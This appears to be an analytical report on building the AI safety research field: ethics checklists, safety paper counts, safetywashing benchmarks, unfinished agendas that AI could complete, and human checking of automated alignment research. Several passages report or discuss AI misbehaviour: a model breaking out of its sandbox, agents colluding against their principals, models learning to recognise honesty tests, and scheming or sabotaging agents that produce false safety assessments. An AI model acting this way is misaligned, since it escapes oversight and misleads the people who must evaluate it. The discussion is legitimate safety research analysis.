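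The checklist had a measurable effect on at least one practice. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examines NeurIPS papers that relied on hired online workers to produce data. Few such papers mentioned research ethics in 2018 or 2019. In 2020, 6 of 34 discussed review by an ethics board and 4 disclosed what the workers were paid. After the checklist was introduced, disclosure of pay rose sharply, but other disclosures did not rise significantly. Authors may have been willing to report pay because it is a single number that most of them already know.

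NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but tells authors they need no section on broader impacts. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, reproduces the current instructions. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review, but an answer of "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. ICML made the task even easier. According to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), it gave authors with little to say a ready-made sentence acknowledging many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

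Under rules like these, authors learn to treat the question as paperwork. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) makes the same complaint about checklists in AI music research, where many authors write no statement and others avoid the ethical implications of their work. Publishing the answers might help, because a norm depends on what peers can see. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that language-processing conferences would start publishing each author's completed checklist with the paper.

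### Whether authors changed their research

A better test is what authors do when nobody can make them comply. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) applied this test to ICLR, a third major conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged over ethics, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers and confirmed 446 by hand.

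| What authors did about the flagged concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 |
| Mainly changed the wording | 153 |
| Changed methods, procedures or both | 76 |

So 83% left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. The other 17% made changes such as adding safety evaluations, removing identifying details from data or restricting access to it. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 full review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection, when new reviewers might not notice the problem. One author called peer review "really about an editorial process".

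Nishi and colleagues couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and they looked only at papers that had failed at least once. Only three authors agreed to interviews. Still, if a behaviour disappears when enforcement ends, the rule behind it has probably not become a norm. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and starting ethics review before the experiments begin. Either reform could be in place within a year or two, but authors might follow these rules, too, only while they are enforced.

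### Safety's share of machine learning research

Researchers have also taken up safety without being required to. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

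The two counts overlap heavily, and both used DeepSeek language models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Estimates also depend heavily on how safety is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted reliability as well as safety and found 1,178 such papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. An older Georgetown University study, reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), put safety at about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022. The growth is too large to be an effect of classification, but the percentages are approximate.

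Most of the new papers come from people outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The true number for 2026 is somewhat higher because the search missed some affiliations. This is the best evidence that safety has become a normal subject for machine learning researchers to choose. It is much weaker evidence that field-builders caused the change, since the fastest growth followed the release of ChatGPT, which got many people interested in language models and their failures.

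The topics are uneven too. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers concern interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 of 2,182 papers deal with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, or control, which means safeguards that should work even if a model is untrustworthy. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 101 papers on the same four topics out of 2,328, which is still only about 4%. Much of this work appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts rather than at conferences. The conferences have therefore taken up the safety topics most like ordinary machine learning and largely left out those that matter most if an AI system might try to escape control.

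Silva objects to the label for a different reason. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of abstracts on AI ethics, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva attributes this to the safety movement's intellectual roots, which Silva says include eugenics. A count of abstracts can't establish that, and Silva acknowledges that the definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics from the start. But Silva found several papers, published as ethics research, showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. A safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them. People who promote a safety norm are also promoting a view of which harms safety research should address.

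### What researchers think of safety work

AI researchers' opinions about safety changed long before their research did. In 2016, 49% of those surveyed thought society should prioritize safety research more than it did. That rose to 69% in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 70% for the 2023 survey. Yet only 1.5% of the 2023 conference papers in Silva's count were about safety.

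Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those invited. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should teach the basic concepts first. That might work, but the survey shows only a correlation, and people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it.

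AI researchers seldom raise the largest risks unprompted. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 4% alignment or control, and 3% existential risk.

These results are compatible, because a person can think catastrophic risk deserves research and still worry more about fraud. They suggest a new safety centre would meet little hostility from other machine learning researchers. It would be much harder to persuade people who already approve of safety work to change their own habits.

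### How much academia contributed already

The conferences' recent growth bears on an older argument that universities were doing a lot of safety research without calling it that. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the useful share of all AI research as:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at making present systems safe. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with present safety. SL is the part of present safety research that also helps align a much more advanced system.

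Suppose C is 90%, S is 10%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, all invented numbers. The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.45%. The post estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI. If the number was 90,000, about 1,300 of them would be doing relevant research. The post assumed that this work was 80% less effective than research aimed directly at AGI, which makes it equivalent to the work of about 260 dedicated researchers. It counted fewer than 100 people who had recently posted on the AI Alignment Forum, so academia's accidental contribution looked at least comparable to that of people working on the problem deliberately.

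A critic in the comments thought the discount should be much larger, because the core problems of alignment need people who are trying to solve them. The critic guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work by value. If that field had 100 people, the 1,300 academics would have contributed only as much as 43 of them, a discount of about 97%. The critic also noted that the post listed nine relevant academic advances over roughly two decades, and named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more important. The writer replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind.

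A formula in which every term is a guess can't settle this question. The post correctly predicted that academia would do more safety research, but the list of conference topics also gives the critic considerable support. The writer agreed with the sceptics of academia about timing, and advised people with very short timelines to do something other than pursue an academic career.

### When a safety score measures capability

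Benchmarks spread quickly, and a poor one can spread a bad habit just as fast. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined this problem by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. If the most capable models also get the best safety scores, a developer can expect its next model to score higher even without doing any safety work.

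Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They proposed defining safety research as work towards goals that are measurably distinct from general capability gains.

When a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a higher score is poor evidence that *extra* safety work achieved anything. The benchmark can still have value, because a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is useful, since it can be unrelated to both capability and any serious danger.

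Some later work makes a similar distinction. Silva, for example, did not count general gains in reliability as safety. But 94% of the safety papers Silva counted rely on automated metrics, and fewer than 1% use evidence from deployed systems. Most of the field still depends on the kind of measurement that Ren and colleagues questioned, so a centre that wants to improve norms might do more good by discrediting a bad benchmark than by publishing a new one.

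### Cryptographers and safety by design

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to replace much of this testing with something stricter. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement is true without revealing why); Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to help start it.

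RESI wants AI developers to follow the example of cryptography. Designers of codes used to invent a scheme, wait for someone to break it and patch the hole. Later, researchers wrote exact definitions of security and built schemes that met them under stated mathematical assumptions, and some of those schemes have survived decades of attack. AI developers would similarly state a safety property in advance, then design a system whose guarantees people can analyse before anyone uses it. If developers came to expect this of one another, passing a set of tests would no longer be enough to call a model safe.

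The analogy with cryptography may not hold. A cryptographer can define security by what an attacker can learn or forge, but it is far less clear how to define safety for a system that gives advice, writes software and acts in a world its designers can't describe completely. RESI accepts that some definitions will fail, and counts proofs that a goal is impossible as progress. It also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several models, tools and institutions, a setting where a proof about one component could easily become irrelevant.

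RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough, but it also gives better reasons. Its researchers will use AI throughout to test definitions and to write and check proofs, and AI has become very good at mathematics. Definitions and impossibility results could also inform current systems before the larger programme is finished, which is a plausible partial benefit. But RESI has not yet settled its working groups' topics or leaders, and even with a good definition, it would still have to persuade companies that have already invested heavily in another way of building AI. RESI expects them to adopt its designs if these make models easier to release without making them less useful, and it plans to stay in touch with them through visiting researchers.

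### Institutions under strain

Norms depend on institutions that can tell careful work from careless work, and AI has made that harder. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap. Moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and they rose again in October despite the limit.

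Conferences have the same problem. The ten in Silva's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. At ICLR, ethics flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which about 70% of respondents thought that publishing rejected papers with their authors' names would deter people from submitting poor AI-written work, and 56% opposed official reviews written by AI.

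A reviewer with too many papers is unlikely to check whether a safety claim follows from a benchmark. Rules are therefore a weaker way to change norms than they were in 2020. Because trained reviewers are scarce, a new centre would also have useful work to do straight away.

### Companies, competition and popularity

Even a healthy conference might not influence the systems that matter. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, and the most capable are also the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters in a model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for alignment researchers to register their plans in advance and release data, models and evaluation tools from the start. Universities are already partway there,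 but the worst secrecy is increasingly at the companies with the most capable systems. (Releasing everything would also conflict with another safety norm, which the NeurIPS code of ethics endorses: people should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse.)

Researchers at companies and universities often work together, though. About a third of the papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had authors from both. In the count of safety papers that runs to 2026, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Company researchers and academics read the same research, compete on the same benchmarks and hire from the same doctoral programmes. Their shared habits probably have more effect on how company researchers run experiments than on whether their employers delay a product.

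Competition limits how far norms can lead companies to accept delays. If authors abandon a promised change after one rejection, a company is unlikely to give up months of its lead to win the approval of outside researchers. Companies are more likely to adopt habits that take little effort, such as running a standard test, reporting the failures and recording who decided to release the model. A norm is also harder to abandon if employees at every leading company share it, because managers then can't easily replace the people who object. But such agreement takes years to build, and one company that ignores it can put pressure on all the others.

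Once "safety" helps a paper get published, researchers have a reason to use the word for whatever they were already doing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that field-builders should work on the quality and relevance of the research, not just the number of papers. That seems right, and it favours slow work, because supervisors and textbook writers can explain why a question matters, while a benchmark only rewards people for answering it.

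Some safety methods also make AI more capable. A model that is not easily confused by noise is both safer and more useful, and one that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. These methods spread fastest because companies profit from them, so companies would probably have adopted many of them without any field-building. They may also bring transformative AI closer. Ren and colleagues' test helps direct effort towards safety goals that general progress will not reach by itself. Companies have the least reason to adopt methods for reaching those goals, so peer expectations matter most for these methods but are also hardest to establish.

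All this justifies only a small early payoff for the university centre in the running example. Suppose its reviewing, benchmarks and teaching are worth 0.5 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029 and 2 if it arrives between 2030 and 2032. Under the forecast with an 80% chance of early arrival, this adds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 to the centre's score. This and the early policy advice together raise the score from 1.0 to 2.6, still below the one-year project's 3.5. Under the forecast with a 50% chance of early arrival, the centre scores about 4.6 and the project 2.7. Both of the centre's scores assume that the same professors have time to advise a ministry, review papers and teach.

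## Unfinished research that AI systems could complete

A university centre would also do research of its own, and much of it would be unfinished if transformative AI arrived early. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could still be useful, because AI systems could take it over. The argument has three premises:

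1. AI systems will do much of the research on alignment, either with human colleagues or alone.
2. People can direct AI better along a line of research that they already partly understand.
3. An incomplete agenda therefore lets people steer AI towards that line. Without one, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

So work on the agenda has value now, even if people alone would have needed decades to finish it. Someone who is sure that AI will automate research in 2028 can accept every step of this argument, whereas Ord's case for slow work depends on the chance that AI arrives late.

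The argument also depends on several assumptions that Nesov doesn't spell out. There must be a period when AI can do the research and people can still choose what it works on. The agenda must be roughly right, and somebody with access to the AI must pick it up. The AI must also not be so capable that it would have got just as far without the agenda. Most replies to Nesov's post dispute one of these assumptions.

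### What an AI could take from agent foundations

Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Researchers in this field ask what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs, and how such a system would reason about itself and others. They hope the answers will hold for AI far more capable than today's. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, Levine (2026) describes one line of work that an AI could continue.

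In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. But Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem. If □φ means "φ has a proof in the system", the theorem is:

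If the system proves (□φ → φ), then the system proves φ.

Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves φ itself, and both programs cooperate.

This FairBot searches proofs of unlimited length, so it might run forever. The researcher Andrew Critch designed a version that searches only proofs up to length k, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. How large k has to be is an open problem.

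An AI can do a lot with a question like that, because people have already supplied the definitions and a solved case, and have specified exactly what to find out. In July 2026, while checking the problem for Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, Duclaux and colleagues wrote nine programs of this kind in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and proved by hand how each pair would play. Their AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 results again on its own.

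The judgement that the problem matters is harder to hand over to an AI. Real AI systems usually can't read one another's code, and nobody knows how to prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. Levine warns that agents transparent to one another might also collude against the people they work for. Some researchers prefer programs that simulate their opponent instead of searching for proofs. An AI could find k without helping anyone decide between simulation and proof search.

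Much of the field has no questions this exact. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how to tell whether a machine learning system is an agent or contains one, but researchers don't agree on a definition of "agent". Levine sets out two candidates, one defining an agent as something that maximises expected utility and the other as a predictor that acts to make its preferred predictions come true. An AI could work out the consequences of either. To choose between them, it would need to know what the definition is for, which cases it has to cover and why earlier attempts failed. It can use that knowledge if somebody has written it down, but researchers often don't.

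The whole approach may also be mistaken. Altair writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use, and that it is hard even to think of a relevant experiment. A critic argues in a reply that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes anything real. The critic sees no reason to expect a theory of agents to apply to the first powerful systems if it explains nothing about humans or current AI models. Faster proofs would not fix that, but if a theory makes predictions, an AI could test them on existing models with very little effort.

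### An agenda and people who can explain it

If Nesov is right, a field-building programme needs to produce a clear agenda, not a finished theory, before AI arrives. The agenda needs definitions, exact questions and a record of what has failed, and the programme needs people who can explain it. Levine's public repository of open problems is an inexpensive start.

Explaining to AI systems what research to do may be hard. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* imagines a safety researcher at an AI company who is about to set a swarm of agents to work for a week, and asks what the researcher should type. "Solve AI alignment" is too vague to be useful. If the researcher knows what a solution would look like, the agents can aim for it and test whether they have found it. But researchers often start with only a direction, such as a suspicion that something is wrong with a result, and have to decide which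 leads to follow as they appear. Research in agent foundations often works this way, so the field needs people who know why one lead looks more promising than another.

A doctoral student might be able to do this after two or three years, well before graduating, so counting only finished degrees understates the programme's partial benefit. But a senior theorist could spend a year writing up what they know without founding anything. Nesov's argument therefore supports long-horizon research more directly than it supports long-horizon institutions.

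It also changes which research people should do first. Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. *You should delay engineering heavy research* makes the same case with an example from space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after a faster one launched in 2040. Conceptual work is more worth starting early if AI is slower to take it over. Jurkovic did allow that building things now has one advantage, because working results make a research direction easier for outsiders to appreciate.

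### Who will have the AI to do it

Jurkovic's main concern was that somebody has to choose to run the research. Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI agents they defer to, to make that choice. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, their agents will probably never pursue it, and the human work on it will be wasted. On this view, researchers should focus on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Good credentials would also make the companies more likely to hire them to supervise agents.

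John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. In his view, no company was far ahead, and outsiders could run whatever research they liked as long as at least one company kept selling access to a leading model. He therefore thought researchers should learn to use AI well themselves.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they would keep much more of that power for their own projects, and outsiders couldn't compete. Finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI is finished even sooner. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling computing power, and also doubted that alignment research would be short of it.

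Thane Ruthenis described how public access to the best AI models might end. A model good enough at hacking could bring lawsuits and political pressure, so a company might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress sped up enough, even a 90-day delay in public access might leave the public with models as far behind the best as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Part of this happened a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. An article by Kai Williams, reprinted in Fred Talks (2026), describes how an early version broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and emailed a safety researcher to say so. But outsiders soon had access to that level of capability. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By July Levine was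 using Fable to write open problems.

OpenAI's Astra followed a similar course. In August, Zvi predicted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that everyone would soon have a model as good. Levine's paper, dated 13 September, acknowledges GPT-6 Astra's help with revisions, so at least one university mathematician waited about six weeks for access. Outsiders may not have needed to wait that long. According to a reader's comment at the newsletter Understanding AI, the mathematician Levent Alpöge reproduced five of Astra's ten results with Fable, though he had by then moved to Anthropic and may have had more computing power than a customer would.

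Wentworth's prediction has held up fairly well so far. The low cost of theoretical work also supports it. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten results at under $2,000, which a small institute could afford. Teixeira's worry is much more serious for research that involves training large models, which costs far more. Ruthenis's warning also still applies, because a six-week delay would matter more during a fast takeoff than it did in 2026.

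Academic credentials already make it easier to get access to AI tools. OpenAI advertised free use of its best tools for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, but rpd points out in *rpd's shortform* that the offer is a year's subscription for faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years, so an independent theorist has to pay. This is a small advantage for a university centre, since anyone with a modest grant could buy the same subscription.

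### How much an unfinished agenda is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. It would also take time away from work that could help sooner. The factor of ten is an informed guess that Charbel-Raphaël didn't derive, but it helps show how much the value of such research depends on the discount for short timelines.

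In the running example, the six-year programme is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives after 2032. Suppose the programme is an agent foundations group that does no policy work, and that its unfinished agenda is worth 1 if transformative AI arrives sooner.

| Chance of arrival by end of 2029 / 2030 to 2032 / after 2032 | Group, if unfinished work is worth 0 | Group, if unfinished work is worth 1 | One-year project |
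|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 80 / 10 / 10% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Under the second forecast, the group would match the project only if the unfinished agenda were worth about 2.8, which means discounting it by a factor of between three and four instead of ten. Even the score of 1.9 depends on somebody with a capable AI using the agenda. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the score falls to about 1.5.

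An agenda could also do harm. Charbel-Raphaël warned that if current agent foundations research is misguided, passing it on could entrench bad ideas, and that it might be better to give future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. This is a serious problem for Nesov's argument, because an agenda that steers AI effectively will do so whether or not it is right. A partial remedy is to hand over rival definitions with the best objections to each, and to start separate teams of agents from different definitions.

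Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on slow theoretical work have an obvious interest in believing it still matters. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the argument could still be right. One sign of rationalisation would be a theorist who accepts the argument but doesn't change what they do, since anyone who takes it seriously should be writing down what they know and finding out which parts of their work current AI can already do.

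Other replies questioned whether people could trust the AI. One commenter, Haiku, wrote that the AI people want as an assistant is misaligned, that safety research is far behind capabilities research, and that the argument is just a way to cope. Another thought Nesov was assuming that a powerful AI would have few aims of its own. A third replied that current systems have few aims of their own, so the assumption isn't absurd.

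Distrust of AI partly supports Nesov's argument, because the less people trust an AI's judgement about what to study, the more they need an agenda of their own. A proof in Lean is also valid whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. But Lean can't check whether a definition of safety captures what people care about, so a system could mislead people through the definition, and human experts would have to catch that. No agenda will help if the AI would sabotage whatever people give it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* accepts that automation could fail in many ways but still recommends trying extremely hard, because making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of work in very little time.

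### Whether AI still needs a human start

AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that the handover Nesov described can happen. In 2019 Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture that they couldn't settle, then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two other people, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian and Larson's unfinished work was useful because they had stated the question precisely, and they didn't need to run the AI themselves. The ten problems that Astra solved had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. (As Willison notes, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.)

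The same progress could make it less valuable for humans to start the research. In a physics result described by Anthropic (2026), people chose the problem, set up the framework and verified the answer, but GPT-5.2 supplied the conjecture. Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. Levine had Sol check whether the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and started the repository with those that passed. If AI can also write the agenda, a human agenda may save it only a few days.

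*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested how human guidance affects AI agents' research. In the experiment, nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's help. When each agent got its own short, vague starting direction, the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt their results.

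In the August study of common alignment failures, by contrast, human guidance made no difference. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 30 runs an idea from an experienced researcher and let another 30 choose their own, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. However, every run began with a survey of the published research, so the experiment tested the value of one more human idea, not what the agents could have done without the field's earlier work. The value of that earlier work is closer to what Nesov is defending.

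Both experiments also used problems with a numerical score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less neat. Agent foundations has no score that rises as a definition of "agent" improves, so an AI can't find a good definition simply by trying hundreds.

Theorists' experience with AI was much less impressive at the start of the year. In the March 2026 thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of the researcher David Lorell wrote that language models worked best as a better search engine and were almost always useless for anything novel. After Fable and Sol came out, the colleague wrote that AI had greatly sped up their coding but was otherwise still mostly a search engine. Another reply said it was too early to judge the two new models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered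 math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics. AI has proved harder theorems since then, but when it proves a famous conjecture, it is still answering a question that people posed.

Unfinished human research is therefore likely to keep its value longest where AI can't quickly recreate it. One commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, where scientists follow the same people for decades and no AI can collect those years of data in a week. Agent foundations has no comparable data, and its theorems are the part AI can most easily reproduce. A group that expects AI soon should therefore spend less time proving theorems and more time explaining which definitions matter for safety, and why.

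## Human experts who direct and check automated safety research

Someone has to explain the research to the AI and then judge its work, and a university centre could train people to do this. As AI makes experiments easier to run, research becomes limited by how well people can choose what to study and tell whether a result is real. Researchers learn these skills over years of practice alongside people who already have them, so the field should start training them now.

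An expert's time becomes more valuable as AI gets better at experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: eight to write code and run experiments, and two to choose the question and check the answer. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the project takes about 2.1 weeks, nearly all of it spent on judgement. A researcher who used to finish about five projects a year can then finish 25, so an extra week of that researcher's time produces almost five times as much research as before.

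The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the judgement still taking two weeks. If AI also learns to choose questions and check answers, the expert will no longer be scarce.

### Experiments without a good target

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the alignment work that AI might take over into three types. Empirical research includes finding out which training methods raise a model's score on an honesty test. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is engineering, such as auditing a particular model's data or monitoring the model during training.

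Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and metrics as conceptual research, although the people who run the experiments usually do this work too and often find it the hardest part. AI companies are already automating the skills that empirical research needs, because capabilities research needs the same ones. Conceptual research is harder to automate because no computer can check whether someone has made progress. The field may therefore get large numbers of automated experiments before it has good metrics for them to target, which makes it more urgent to specify those metrics well.

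Suppose a swarm of agents raises a model's honesty score from 80 to 99. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Cotton-Barratt warns that people could become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, optimising hard for the best available metric could produce a worse model than following a sensible training process and ignoring the score.

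Human judgement therefore matters most in conceptual research, especially in the choice of metrics. It matters less in direct work, much of which means reading more training data than any team of people could get through. Cotton-Barratt wants AI to take over the conceptual work eventually and suggests ways to help it learn, but concludes that anyone who could automate this work well would have more or less solved alignment. On that view, experts are needed until alignment is more or less solved. The danger is that AI takes over conceptual research before it can do the work well, because it is cheap and sounds convincing.

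### How an honest AI could produce a false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues describe how that might happen. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps human researchers study the next one. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

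They focus on assessments that look convincing but are wrong. They set aside sabotage, as well as failures that everyone can see, since people would at least know about those failures.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp because experts can agree on whether the answer is right. Others are fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they abandoned the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory.

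In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Capabilities researchers can quickly check whether a change worked by running a benchmark. Alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does something catastrophic, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models with deliberate flaws. They then have to judge what the results imply about the model itself. If they are too optimistic, the developer may deploy the model before anyone notices the mistake.

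An error can sit inside a single study. An agent might, for instance, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing. Errors can also appear when people combine studies that are each sound. Imagine ten papers that all suggest a new agent is safe. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that it is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%, which is some fifty times higher. (These numbers are invented too, but the example of ten papers with a shared assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues.)

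Human researchers also make both kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot, mainly because training rewards work that human judges approve of, which removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, gave a similar example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A human reviewer whose skill stays fixed is like the weak opponent.

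AI mistakes may also look nothing like human ones. Copies of one model share blind spots, and together they can write far more than reviewers have time to read. Eventually the research may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

In the early stages of this plan, people would still do most of the important judging. They would set targets, decide whether a result holds outside the experiment, and make the overall assessment. Later they would act more like a funding body that reads reports and allocates resources. More experts would clearly help in the early stages. But if human judgement is systematically wrong about some question, new reviewers with the same training will approve the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training judges more carefully would help but probably wouldn't be enough. They put more hope in training agents to do such tasks reliably.

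So the paper is better evidence that checking is hard than that more checkers would solve the problem. Reviewers' shared biases are part of that problem, which suggests that training a cryptographer or statistician who questions the field's assumptions may help more than training another graduate of the same fellowship.

### What people found when they checked AI's research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips, without internet access, and told each to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline. It compared their results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

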